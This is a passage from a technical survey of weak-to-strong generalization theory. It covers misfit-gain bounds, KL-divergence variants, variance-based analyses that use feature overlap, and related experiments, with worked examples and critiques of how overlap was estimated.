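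The supervisor's weight on $a$ is too low by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to its error. It has no access to $b$, which adds 1, and its weight of 0.5 on the irrelevant feature $c$ adds another 0.25. Its total error is 1.5.

A student trained on these labels learns $1.5a$. It reproduces the supervisor's mistake on $a$, a shared feature, because doing so fits the labels best. It gives no weight to $b$, a student-only feature, because the labels don't vary with it. It can't reproduce the $0.5c$, because $c$ is a supervisor-only feature. The student's error is therefore 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and both the misfit and the gain are 0.25. All of the gain comes from dropping $c$. Most of the student's remaining error comes from $b$, on which it does no better than the supervisor.

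Other supervisors with features $a$ and $c$ give different results for the same student and task:

| Supervisor's output | Supervisor's error | Misfit, equal to the gain | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5a$ | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| $1.5a+0.5c$ | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| $1.5a+1.5c$ | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| $2a+0.71c$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Increasing the weight on $c$ from 0 to 1.5 raises the gain from 0 to 2.25, but the trained student is the same each time. The gain rises only because the supervisor makes larger errors that the student's features cannot reproduce. PGR, calculated here from squared errors, rises for the same reason, from 0.17 to 0.64 as the weight on $c$ goes from 0.5 to 1.5.

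The supervisors $1.5a+0.5c$ and $2a+0.71c$ make a more informative comparison because they have the same error. The second produces a better student because it gets the coefficient of $a$ right and makes more of its error on $c$. Errors on supervisor-only features therefore help the final model only if they replace errors on shared features.

### When the student cannot quite represent the task

Few real tasks are an exact weighted sum of a model's features. Suppose the truth also depends on $c$, with weight $\gamma$, so that it is $2a+b+\gamma c$, and the supervisor's output is $1.5a+rc$. The student still learns $1.5a$, and the misfit is $r^2$. But dropping $c$ now removes something useful. The supervisor's error on $c$ is $(r-\gamma)^2$, the student's is $\gamma^2$, and the gain is

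$$(r-\gamma)^2-\gamma^2=r^2-2r\gamma.$$

With $r=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the gain falls from 0.25 to 0.15, even though the ceiling model's error is only 0.01. At $\gamma=0.25$ the gain is zero. At $\gamma=0.5$ the supervisor treats $c$ correctly, and the student does worse than the supervisor by 0.25, which equals the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues extend the theorem to this situation and to students that see only $n$ examples. Let $\varepsilon$ be the squared error of the best function in $V$, that is, of an ideal ceiling model. If all outputs are bounded, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

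$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}+O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})+O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{C}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right)+O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right),$$

where $C$ measures how flexible the set of heads is. The $O$ notation hides constant factors, so the bound can't give a numerical guarantee for a particular pair of models.

The square root matters because $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. It cannot be avoided in general, as the example shows. There, $\varepsilon = \gamma^2$, and the gain falls short of the misfit by $2r\gamma = 2r\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The terms for finite data also shrink slowly, since halving them takes 16 times as many examples.

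### Classification and the direction of the loss

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a version of the theorem for classification, where the usual loss is cross-entropy. This loss is small when the model puts high probability on the correct answer. They measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

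$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the probabilities $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise. If the student's set of functions is convex and contains the truth, its cross-entropy on the true task is at most the supervisor's cross-entropy minus the average of $D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{supervisor})$. The proof is again a projection. KL divergence belongs to the Bregman divergences, a family that also includes squared error, and a version of Pythagoras' theorem holds for all of them.

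KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. The theorem's guarantee applies to a student that minimises reverse KL, $D(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{supervisor})$, but ordinary training on the supervisor's labels minimises forward KL, $D(\text{supervisor}\,\|\,\text{student})$. Both are zero when the student reproduces the labels exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the student can't do so or hasn't yet learned to.

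Convexity is another difficulty, because the average of two linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier. A linear classifier applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to a weighted sum to get a probability between 0 and 1. With one input variable $x$, the average of $\sigma(10x)$ and the constant 0.5 runs from 0.25 to 0.75, while any single sigmoid that rises with $x$ approaches 0 and 1. Mulgund and Pabbaraju address this by giving the student $k$ heads on the same features and letting it learn how to average them. The guarantee then holds up to an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$, or like $\sqrt{m/k}$ on a task with $m$ classes, provided no head gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

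Yao and colleagues independently prove the same inequality for reverse KL and add a version for limited data. They present training only the last linear layer as a case that satisfies the convexity condition. The layer's weighted sums do satisfy it, but the theorem requires it of the probabilities, where the sigmoid example shows it can fail. The inequality therefore does not directly cover an ordinary linear classifier, even one trained with reverse KL. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that it also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

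In practice, reverse KL seems to help a little. Yao and colleagues tested six pairings of four GPT-2 sizes on two chat-preference datasets, training each student on 4,000 examples. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 cases. With one of the reverse losses (reverse KL or a reversed cross-entropy), the student did at least as well as its supervisor in 10 of the 12. It did worse in the other two despite the theorem, and Yao and colleagues warn that the theorem's assumptions may fail for complex models trained on little data. With larger models, from the Qwen2.5 family, reverse KL beat forward KL by only 0.07 to 0.22 percentage points, or about 3 to 9 items on a test set of 4,000.

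### How closely the gain follows the misfit

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data. A random five-layer network turned 8 inputs into 16 features, and the true answers were weighted sums of these features. The supervisor was a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one, both pretrained on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. On each of 100 new tasks, they trained the supervisor's linear head on 2,000 true answers, then trained the student's linear head on 2,000 of the supervisor's answers. In other versions, they gave the student the true features, or made both models by adding random noise to the weights of the five-layer network, with five times as much noise for the supervisor.

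In all three versions, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. When the student has the true features, this is hardly evidence about neural networks, because the equation for linear heads already implies it, apart from limited data and incomplete training. The other two versions are a stronger test because the student's features were only approximately right. The pattern also held when Charikar and colleagues passed the head's output through a curved function such as a sigmoid, which makes the set of functions non-convex.

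Charikar and colleagues then predicted properties of molecules, such as how well they dissolve. The student was a 12-layer model pretrained for 100 passes over molecular data. The supervisors had only two layers, varied in width, and were pretrained for two passes. Charikar and colleagues report that the misfit accurately describes the gain here too, but their averages show sizeable gaps. If the gain equalled the misfit, the supervisor's error minus the misfit would equal the student's error. On the Lipop dataset, the student's error exceeded that difference by 0.04 to 0.17, with student errors between about 1.1 and 1.2. On ESOL, the widest supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, while its student's error was 1.39. A squared error can't be negative, so the exact theorem can't apply to that case. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms of the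 extended theorem are not negligible.

The two language experiments largely followed the same trend as the other tests. In one, a 110-million-parameter BERT student scored school essays on six qualities, supervised by smaller BERT models. In the other, models rated French reviews of public services, and the eight supervisors came from two model families.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju found a looser relation in classification. They used the smallest GPT-2 as the supervisor on four language tasks and three larger GPT-2 models as students, each with 100 heads on frozen features. Larger students had greater misfit and lower loss on the true task. The misfit was consistently larger than the gain, although the theorem allows it to be larger only by a small error from using a limited number of heads. One major reason was that even students trained on true labels couldn't solve the tasks perfectly. When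 Mulgund and Pabbaraju measured the supervisor and the student against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels, the gain and the misfit were much closer.

That check leaves out the part of the task that the student can't represent, where dropping a feature that only the supervisor has does harm. The check supports the theorem, but because of this omission, misfit overstates the improvement on the real task. The rise in misfit with student size is also weak evidence about similarity. The larger students probably had better features for the task, which alone could have lowered their loss.

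### Swapping the two roles

Charikar and colleagues repeated the artificial experiments with the roles swapped, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one. In the version with noisy copies of the true network, the less noisy copy became the supervisor. The misfit now matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor, and the plots mirrored the earlier ones.

This happens because the better model, as supervisor, has almost no error, so the student's error against its labels is almost the same as the student's error on the task. In the formula for the three-feature example, this is the case where $r$ equals $\gamma$ and the gain is minus the misfit.

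Symmetric similarity scores can't distinguish the original experiment from the swapped one. Misfit can't either if it is the same size in both. The student gains if the features it lacks are irrelevant to the task and loses if they are useful for it.

A bigger model doesn't always have better features. Charikar and colleagues also ran the experiment with less pretraining data, cutting it from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The eight-layer network was again the student, but the results resembled those of the swapped experiment, with misfit matching the student's loss. The larger model was effectively the weaker one, because the simpler network had learned better features from so little data.

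### What misfit adds to measures of similarity

For a linear head, misfit is the variance in the supervisor's output that no weighted sum of the student's features can explain, which makes it close to a directed measure of feature similarity. The linear-regression $R^2$ from the student to the supervisor, $R^2(s\to w)$, measures how well the student's features explain all the supervisor's features, including those the supervisor's head doesn't use.

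In the three-feature example, every supervisor has the features $a$ and $c$, and the student has $a$ and $b$. In every row of the table, $R^2(s\to w)$, linear CKA and the mean squared cosine of the principal angles are all 0.5, yet the misfit ranges from 0 to 2.25 and the student's error from 1 to 1.25. A feature measure can show that misfit is possible, but the amount of misfit depends on how heavily the supervisor's head relies on the features the student lacks.

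Misfit can be measured only after the student has trained, so someone who wants to use it to choose a supervisor must first train a student under each candidate. Calculating misfit requires no true labels, but interpreting it requires some knowledge of the task, because the same amount of misfit can accompany a gain or a loss.

Misfit can also arise without a difference in features. In the SciQ experiment, the students had every feature their supervisors had but still didn't agree with them completely. Burns and colleagues put this down to limited data and to light regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. Suppose both models have only the feature $a$, the truth is $2a$, and the penalty makes the student's weight a fifth smaller than the supervisor's. If the supervisor's weight is too high and it outputs $3a$, the student learns $2.4a$, so the misfit is 0.36 and the error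 falls from 1 to 0.16. If the supervisor's weight is too low and it outputs $1.5a$, the student learns $1.2a$, so the misfit is 0.09 and the error rises from 0.25 to 0.64.

Restricting the student's weights is compatible with the theorem because the set of functions with small enough weights is still convex, but that set must contain the true function. With a limit of 2.4 on the weight, the true weight of 2 is allowed, and the gain of 0.84 is larger than the misfit. A limit of 1.2 excludes the true weight, so the guarantee no longer holds.

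Early stopping can have a similar effect, because a student that stops before it has fitted the labels will disagree with its supervisor whatever features the two models have. A low agreement rate after training is therefore poor evidence that two models represent a task differently, unless the researcher has varied the length of training and the strength of any penalty. The agreement results of Burns and colleagues are hard to interpret for this reason, because their students trained briefly on limited data and the students' features could also change.

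The theorem also takes the supervisor's errors as given. In the three-feature example, a supervisor with unlimited true labels would learn $2a$, the best that its features allow, and would give $c$ no weight. Its errors on $a$ and $c$ must therefore come from something other than the limits of its features, such as the small number of true labels it trained on.

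## Random label errors in shared and unshared features

A supervisor with good enough features for a task can still learn the wrong weights, because it trains on a limited number of labels that contain random errors. Dong and colleagues analyse this source of error on its own. They assume that both models could do the task almost perfectly with unlimited data, so the student's advantage must come from not picking up some of the supervisor's random errors, rather than from representing something the supervisor misses. How many of these errors the student picks up depends on how much the two models' features overlap.

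### Noise, bias and dimension

The label for an input $x$ is the true value $f^*(x)$ plus random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The supervisor fits a linear head to $n$ of these noisy labels by least squares. It then labels $N$ new inputs, and the student fits a linear head on its own features to the supervisor's labels, also by least squares.

The approximation error is the error that remains with the best possible linear head on a model's features. It is $\rho_w$ for the supervisor and $\rho_s$ for the student, and Dong and colleagues assume that $\rho_w+\rho_s$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$.

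A trained model's expected squared error has two parts, variance and bias. The variance is how much its predictions would vary if it were retrained on the same inputs with new random label errors. The bias is the squared error of its average prediction across those retrainings, and it comes from the approximation error. When approximation errors are small, variance makes up most of the total.

A model's intrinsic dimension ($d_w$ for the weak model, $d_s$ for the strong one) is the number of independent directions in which its features vary, which can be far smaller than the number of features. ResNet50, an image network, computes 2,048 features, but on a set of face photographs 522 directions account for 99% of the features' variance. Earlier research found that larger pretrained language models tend to have lower intrinsic dimensions on a given task, so Dong and colleagues expect $d_s$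 to be smaller than $d_w$ in many cases, though their theorem doesn't require it.

The correlation dimension measures the overlap. Let the columns of $V_w$ and $V_s$ be perpendicular directions of unit length that span the two models' feature variation. Then

$$k=\lVert V_s^\top V_w\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles. It lies between 0 and the smaller of $d_w$ and $d_s$. In effect, the models share $k$ directions, the supervisor has $d_w-k$ of its own and the student has $d_s-k$ of its own.

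### How much of the noise reaches the student

When $n$ is much larger than $d_w$, the variances are approximately

$$\text{supervisor: }\;\sigma^2\,\frac{d_w}{n},\qquad\text{student: }\;\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w-k}{n}\right).$$

We can derive the terms by rescaling the supervisor's features into $d_w$ uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. Noise in the $n$ labels gives the weight on each direction a random error with variance of about $\sigma^2/n$, and the variances of these $d_w$ errors add up to the supervisor's variance.

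After training, the supervisor applies these same wrong weights to all $N$ new inputs, so its errors form a consistent pattern that a student with the right features could learn. The student has those features in the $k$ shared directions, so it reproduces the pattern there in full. This gives the term $k/n$, which labeling more inputs with the supervisor cannot reduce.

In the other $d_w-k$ directions, the error pattern is unrelated to the student's features, so for the student it acts like independent noise in each of the $N$ labels. A linear head with $d_s$ adjustable weights fits a share $d_s/N$ of this noise by chance, and the rest averages out. The student-only features matter here only because they increase $d_s$, and with it the share of noise the student fits.

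The part that averages out is the student's misfit, and as in the misfit theorem for linear heads, it equals the gain.

In the car example from Dong and colleagues, the supervisor relies on the design and the student on the logo. Suppose a supervisor trained on few photographs by chance gives too much weight to a sloping roof, and so mislabels some cars. A student that also uses the roofline can learn this mistake. If the student uses only logos, the mislabelled cars are spread across many logos, and the errors cancel with enough examples.

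In this example, the supervisor has $d_w=20$ feature directions and $n=100$ training labels, while the student has $d_s=10$ directions and $N=1{,}000$ labels from the supervisor. In units of $\sigma^2$, the supervisor's variance is $20/100=0.2$. If the supervisor shares all ten of the student's directions, the student's variance is $0.1+0.01\times0.1=0.101$. If they share only two, it is $0.02+0.01\times0.18$, or about 0.022. With ten times as many supervisor labels, the student's variance would fall only to 0.1001 in the first case and 0.0202 in the second.

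The supervisor's own error depends on $d_w$ and $n$ but not on $k$, so it is the same in both cases. Every outcome measure is therefore better with the less similar supervisor.

For Gaussian features, the theorem is exact when $n-d_w-1$ replaces $n$ in both formulas. The table uses this exact version and adds a third supervisor with twice the intrinsic dimension. For comparison, the strong model has a variance of 0.112 when trained directly on the 100 noisy labels, and the ceiling model has a variance of 0.009 when trained on all 1,100 noisy true labels.

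| $d_w$ | Overlap $k$ | Supervisor's variance | Student's variance | PGR | Outperforming ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.253 | 0.128 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.253 | 0.028 | 0.92 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.678 | 0.040 | 0.95 | 2.8 |

The outperforming ratio (the directly trained model's error divided by the student's) is below 1 at an overlap of 10, so direct training on the 100 labels would be the better choice.

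The last row has the highest PGR, but its student is worse than the one in the row above. Doubling $d_w$ made the supervisor much noisier, so the student had more noise to remove.

### Bounds on the relative measures

If approximation error is negligible, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\text{PGR}\ge 1-\frac{k+(d_w-k)\,d_s/N}{d_w},\qquad \text{OPR}\ge\frac{n-d_w-1}{n}\cdot\frac{d_s}{k+(d_w-k)\,d_s/N},$$

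where OPR is the outperforming ratio. In the example these bounds give a PGR of at least 0.89 and an OPR of at least 3.6 at an overlap of 2. At an overlap of 10 they give about 0.5 and 0.78.

The bounds simplify when the number of true labels $n$ is at least of the order of $d_w$ and the number of supervisor labels $N$ is at least of the order of $d_s(d_w/k-1)$. PGR then falls short of 1 by at most a constant times $k/d_w$, and the OPR is at least a constant times $d_s/k$. In the example, the condition on $N$ requires about 90 supervisor labels at an overlap of 2 and about 10 at an overlap of 10. Less similar models need more supervisor labels because more of the noise has to average out.

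With a small, non-zero approximation error, more true labels can make weak-to-strong training look worse in relative terms even as every model improves. The lower bound on PGR is highest at the smallest $n$ that the theorem allows. The bound on OPR rises and then falls, peaking at about 79 labels for the pair with an overlap of 2 if $\rho_w=0.01\sigma^2$ and $\rho_s=0.005\sigma^2$. Beyond that, direct training narrows the gap because it removes noise from the strong model without adding the supervisor's bias.

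### The least overlap two good models can have

Two models that can both represent the same task must have something in common, although an overlap of zero seems best under the formula. Dong and colleagues include the zero-overlap case in their analysis.

This is because they treat the features of both models, and the target, as linear functions of the same underlying variables, and assume the features vary together in a way that makes perpendicular feature directions uncorrelated across inputs. If the overlap is zero, no output of a supervisor head correlates with any output of a student head. The shares of the target's variance that the two models can explain then add up to at most 100%, so if the student can explain 95%, the supervisor can explain at most 5%.

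If both models can explain 99% of the target's variance, the overlap is at least 0.96, so two good models of a single numerical target share at least about one direction. If both can represent membership of each of $K$ classes, they share at least $K-1$ directions. The car example also has a minimum overlap, because a logo and a design that each identify the make must correlate with each other across cars.

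Zero overlap is consistent with the theory because the theory requires approximation error to be small relative to the label noise rather than the target. If the noise is far larger than the target's variance, a model can meet this condition while representing almost none of the task.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. At an overlap of 1, the example student's variance is about 0.012, compared with 0.2 for the supervisor. If that one shared direction is the target, the error the student copies only stretches or shrinks the correct answer. This would usually leave accuracy unchanged on a yes-or-no task decided by the sign of the output.

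The assumption of common underlying variables also hides a measurement problem, because features in two real networks have no matching coordinates. The overlap has to be computed from the principal angles between the networks' output patterns on the same inputs. For jointly Gaussian features, the variance formula holds with $k$ computed this way. Dong and colleagues also state an upper bound of the same form for a wider class of distributions. However, their proof treats perpendicular directions as independent, and outside the Gaussian case uncorrelated features can still depend on each other.

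A second version of the theory covers features whose variation tails off gradually instead of stopping after a fixed number of directions. Both models then train with a penalty on large weights. With well-chosen penalties, the bound on the student's error is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_s\Sigma_w)\,\varrho_s\varrho_w}{nN}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_w$ are the covariance matrices of the strong and weak models' features. The trace $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_s\Sigma_w)$ is large when both models' features vary strongly in the same directions, and $\varrho_s$ or $\varrho_w$ is large when the target lies in directions where that model's features vary little. The bound depends on the product of the number of true labels and the number of supervisor labels, so doubling either number lowers it by the same amount.

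The limit on dissimilarity also applies here. Two models with little in common can't both vary strongly along the target, so if the trace is small, $\varrho_s$ or $\varrho_w$ must be large. The product of the trace, $\varrho_s$ and $\varrho_w$ is at least the square of the target's variance.

### When noise is not the main source of error

Dong and colleagues prove only that the student's bias is at most the supervisor's plus $\rho_s$, so the student's bias could be higher. The student's bias is strictly lower when $\rho_s$ is zero, the supervisor has some bias, and $d_s$ is smaller than $d_w$, but the theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction.

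Suppose in the example $\rho_s$ is zero but $\rho_w$ is $0.3\sigma^2$. The supervisor's bias is then about 0.38 in the same units. Reducing the overlap from 10 to 2 removes 0.10 of variance, but up to 0.38 of bias may remain. With 10,000 true labels instead of 100, the supervisor's variance is only 0.002, so reducing the overlap removes almost no variance.

Dong and colleagues suggest that different students may also suit the two regimes. A low intrinsic dimension helps when noise dominates, but a strong model may need a high one to achieve a low approximation error.

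### Tests on synthetic data

Dong and colleagues first generated Gaussian data with 20,000 variables, of which 300 affected the target. The student used 100 of these and the supervisor 200, with 10, 50 or 90 in common. Each result is an average over 40 runs.

With a noise variance of 0.01 and an overlap of 10, the student beat both its supervisor and the directly trained strong model at moderate $n$ and large $N$, but the directly trained model eventually overtook it as $n$ grew. At an overlap of 90, the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model. PGR and OPR were both higher at lower overlap, and the measured errors followed the formulas closely. At a noise variance of 0.0004, about the size of the two approximation errors combined, the student could fail to beat its supervisor.

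These results confirm the variance formula, but the two models tested are not both good at the task. The target's weights form a random direction among 20,000 variables, and the first 300 of these variables count for progressively less, so the target's variance is about 0.0003 on average. The noise is about 30 times larger. At an overlap of 10, the supervisor's variables cover about 19% of the target's variance and the student's cover about 83%. At an overlap of 90, the supervisor's variables cover about 48%.

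A supervisor trained on 1,000 of these labels would have a variance of 0.0025, roughly eight times the error of always answering zero. The variance formula doesn't depend on the target, so this setting is a fair test of the formula, though a poor guide to how well dissimilar models would do on a task both can represent.

### Tests on images and text

The main test with real data was predicting age from face photographs in UTKFace, with 20,000 images for training and 3,708 for testing. The student was CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, and the supervisors were five ResNets of different depths. Dong and colleagues trained only a linear head on each model. They report higher PGR and OPR when the overlap made up a smaller share of the supervisor's intrinsic dimension.

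However, their estimate of the overlap can't detect similarity between two models. The networks have different numbers of features, so their method links the two sets of directions with a random rotation. This removes any relation between the directions, so the expected estimate depends only on the number of directions in each set. The published values match this expectation, which is $d_s d_w$ divided by the smaller of the two feature counts. The student has 768 features and an intrinsic dimension $d_s$ of 443.

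| Supervisor | Features | $d_w$ | Published overlap | Predicted from dimensions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.64 | 167.86 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 129.97 | 129.79 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.06 | 301.10 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.52 | 354.75 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.90 | 339.75 |

The overlap as a share of $d_w$ is about 0.58 for the three deeper ResNets and 0.86 to 0.87 for the two shallower ones, simply because the deeper ones have more features. The deeper ResNets also have much higher intrinsic dimensions, which can raise PGR without producing a better student. The experiment therefore links the outcome to the supervisor's dimensions but doesn't show whether the supervisors with better results were less similar to CLIP.

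The same problem affects an experiment on ColoredMNIST, where the models sort coloured handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The student was a small version of DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels. The four supervisors were better matched in this comparison, with intrinsic dimensions from 117 to 128. The two with overlaps of 1.7 and 1.9 gave higher PGR and OPR than the two with overlaps of 6.2 and 7.1. But the low-overlap supervisors have 2,048 features, while the high-overlap ones have 512. Multiplying the student's intrinsic dimension by the supervisor's and dividing by the larger of their feature counts gives a value within 8% of the published overlap in all four cases.

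For language, Dong and colleagues fully fine-tuned a student, ELECTRA, with 110 million parameters, and four smaller BERT supervisors to tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews. They measured intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of adjustable parameters that retained 90% of the full model's accuracy. It was 700 for ELECTRA and between 4,000 and 8,500 for the supervisors.

The published overlaps are 81, 39, 26 and 9, from the smallest BERT to the largest. PGR and OPR were better when the overlap was a smaller share of $d_w$. The features are the rates at which the output changes with each parameter. To compare them, Dong and colleagues sampled the same number of parameters from each model, but parameters at the same position in the two samples don't correspond to each other. Unrelated directions would give a similar pattern, with overlaps of about 111, 53, 19 and 7. The overlap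 also falls as the supervisor gets larger, so the results can't separate the effect of similarity from that of size.

Dong and colleagues also ran tests that don't rely on these estimates. They added random noise to the ages in UTKFace and flipped some of the labels in the other two datasets, including up to 30% of the film review labels. PGR and OPR rose with the noise in all three datasets. The theory predicts this, because more noise makes approximation error relatively less important. A worse supervisor can raise PGR, so the rise in PGR alone would be weak evidence, but OPR compares the student with a strong model trained on the same noisy labels. These tests support the claim that students shed random errors, though they don't show that dissimilar features are the reason.

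### Later work on variance and spurious correlations

Later theory also divides error into bias and variance, but in different settings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) does this for Bregman divergences, such as KL divergence. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies a related decomposition to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. The disagreement between supervisor and student then depends on the difference between their average scores, how widely each model's scores vary, and the covariance between the two sets of scores. High covariance reduces disagreement, but it may reflect errors that the two models share. In the account by Dong and colleagues, noise in the shared directions would cause such shared errors and so reduce disagreement.

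*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) extends the original theory more directly. Two of the three researchers also worked on that theory. A spurious correlation links the label to a cue that doesn't determine it. For example, photographs of cows usually show pasture and photographs of camels usually show desert, so a model may rely on the background. The examples that break the pattern, such as a cow in a desert, form a minority group.

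In this model, both networks have the same $d_z$ core features, such as those that describe the animal, and these fully determine the label. The networks differ in how they represent the background and combine it with the core features. The overlap is $d_z(1+r)$, where $r$ is zero when the two background representations have nothing in common and grows as they become more alike. The overlap is therefore always at least $d_z$, which avoids the contradiction of assuming zero overlap when both networks can represent the task.

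If the minority share is the same in the labelled and unlabelled data, the earlier conclusion holds. With enough supervisor labels, the student beats the supervisor, and the gain is larger when their background representations differ. Without spurious correlations, the formulas reduce to those of Dong and colleagues for large samples.

If the minority group's share differs between the supervisor's training data and the unlabelled data, even the least similar student can do worse than its supervisor. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the training data but 10% of the unlabelled data, the test set is evenly balanced, and the two models' background representations have nothing in common. If the supervisor's features separate the two groups strongly enough, the student ends up worse than its supervisor however many supervisor labels it gets. This happens because the supervisor's errors on the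 background no longer average out across the unlabelled examples. The remaining error varies with the core features, which the student shares, so the student learns it as if it were information about the animal.

Liu and colleagues then trained linear heads on the frozen features of five pretrained image models, using four datasets with spurious correlations. When the supervisor had trained on the original imbalanced data, the student's average gain over the supervisor was positive if the unlabelled data was equally imbalanced, and shrank as they balanced the unlabelled data.

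These results are averages over all the model pairs. Liu and colleagues varied similarity only in synthetic data, where the gain fell as similarity rose.

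## Parts of the task that the supervisor cannot represent

The supervisors that Dong and colleagues analyse have good features but noisy labels. A supervisor can also have plenty of accurate labels but features so inadequate that no weighted sum of them comes close to the right answer, in which case more labels would not help. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) analyses what a student learns from such a supervisor. Its results favour supervisors whose features cover more of the student's, whereas the variance theory favours supervisors that share less with the student. Both can be right, because the student picks up both the supervisor's knowledge of the task and its random errors through the features they share.

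### Principal features and the prediction gap

Xue and colleagues also give both models fixed features and train linear heads on them by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The supervisor learns from $n$ true labels and then labels $N$ new inputs for the student. The ceiling model trains on the same $N$ inputs.

Each model's features can be divided into two parts. The principal features are the directions whose variances and correlations with the labels can be estimated reliably from a sample of the given size, so what a head learns through them carries over to new inputs. The remaining directions are non-principal. There may be a huge number of them, but each varies so little that it has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs.

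Two kinds of model meet the conditions. In the first, the features have few effective dimensions compared with the number of inputs, and all of them are principal. In the second, the features have a few strong directions and many faint ones, and the number of faint directions is far larger than the square of the number of inputs (many millions for 1,000 inputs). Whether a direction is principal also depends on the sample size, so one that is too faint to measure with 1,000 inputs can become principal with 100,000.

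The quantity they analyse is the prediction gap,

$$\mathbb{E}(y_s-y_c)^2,$$

where $y_s$ is the trained student's prediction for an input and $y_c$ is the ceiling model's. It measures how far the supervisor's labels pull the student away from what it would have learned from true ones. If the ceiling model is almost perfect, the prediction gap is almost the same as the student's final error. If the ceiling model makes mistakes, but the penalties are small and the features well behaved, the final error is roughly the ceiling model's error plus the prediction gap. In other cases there is only an upper limit: the square root of the final error is at most the sum of the square roots of the other two.

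### Which mistakes the student copies

Let $K_w$ be the table of dot products between the supervisor's principal features for every pair of the student's $N$ training inputs. The supervisor's scaled projection is

$$P_w=\tfrac{1}{N}K_w\left(\tfrac{1}{N}K_w+(\beta_w+\gamma_w)I\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $\beta_w$ is the penalty on the supervisor's weights, and $\gamma_w$ is an extra penalty that its non-principal features effectively add. The student's projection, $P_s$, has the same form.

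Multiplying a list of $N$ labels by $P_w$ gives the part of them that the supervisor's principal features can reproduce. A pattern along a direction of strength $\lambda$ keeps a share $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta_w+\gamma_w)$ of its size. If the penalties $\beta_w$ and $\gamma_w$ add up to 0.1, the share is 0.91 for a strength of 1, 0.5 for a strength of 0.1 and 0.09 for a strength of 0.01. Without penalties, $P_w$ is an ordinary projection onto all the label lists a linear head could produce, and the share no longer depends on strength.

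Now let $y$ be the list of true labels for the same inputs. The supervisor did not train on them, but its own training set teaches it nearly the same head, so its output is close to $P_wy$. The student trains on that output and learns approximately $P_sP_wy$, while the ceiling model learns $P_sy$. The two differ by $P_s(I-P_w)y$. The main theorem says that, with probability approaching 1 as the data grow,

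$$\text{prediction gap}=\frac{1}{N}\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\,y\rVert^2\pm o(1),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for an error that shrinks to zero.

The term $(I-P_w)y$ is the part of the true labels that the supervisor's features cannot reproduce, and it accounts for the supervisor's mistakes. Multiplying by $P_s$ keeps only what the student's principal features can express. The student copies exactly this part because training finds the weights on the student's features that best fit the supervisor's labels, and a mistake changes those weights only if it varies with the features.

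In the earlier example with three uncorrelated features, the truth is $2a+b$. The student has $a$ and $b$, and the supervisor has $a$ and $c$. If the supervisor has enough true labels, it learns $2a$. The student then also learns $2a$, so it does no better than the supervisor.

Suppose the supervisor has the feature $(b+c)/\sqrt2$ in place of $c$. It then learns $2a+0.5b+0.5c$, with an error of 0.5. The student cannot reproduce the $c$ term, so it learns $2a+0.5b$ and has an error of 0.25. All of the gain comes from the supervisor's feature mixing $b$, which the student has, with $c$, which it lacks. If each supervisor feature were either wholly shared with the student or unrelated to the student's features, a student that could represent the truth would not improve on a supervisor trained on unlimited true labels.

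The misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues takes the supervisor's mistakes as given, while Xue and colleagues trace them back to its features.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, reach a similar conclusion for linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example. They split the student's error into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on from the supervisor and error from the student's own training. The student can filter out much of the noise, but parts of the task that fall within what it learns and are missing from the supervisor's features still limit its performance.

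### A Gaussian example

Xue and colleagues work through a case with one principal feature per model. The true label $y$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The student's principal feature is $y$ itself, and the supervisor's is

$$q=\sqrt{\eta}\,y+\sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The number $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the squared correlation between the two models' principal features. Both models also have a very large number of faint features that are pure noise.

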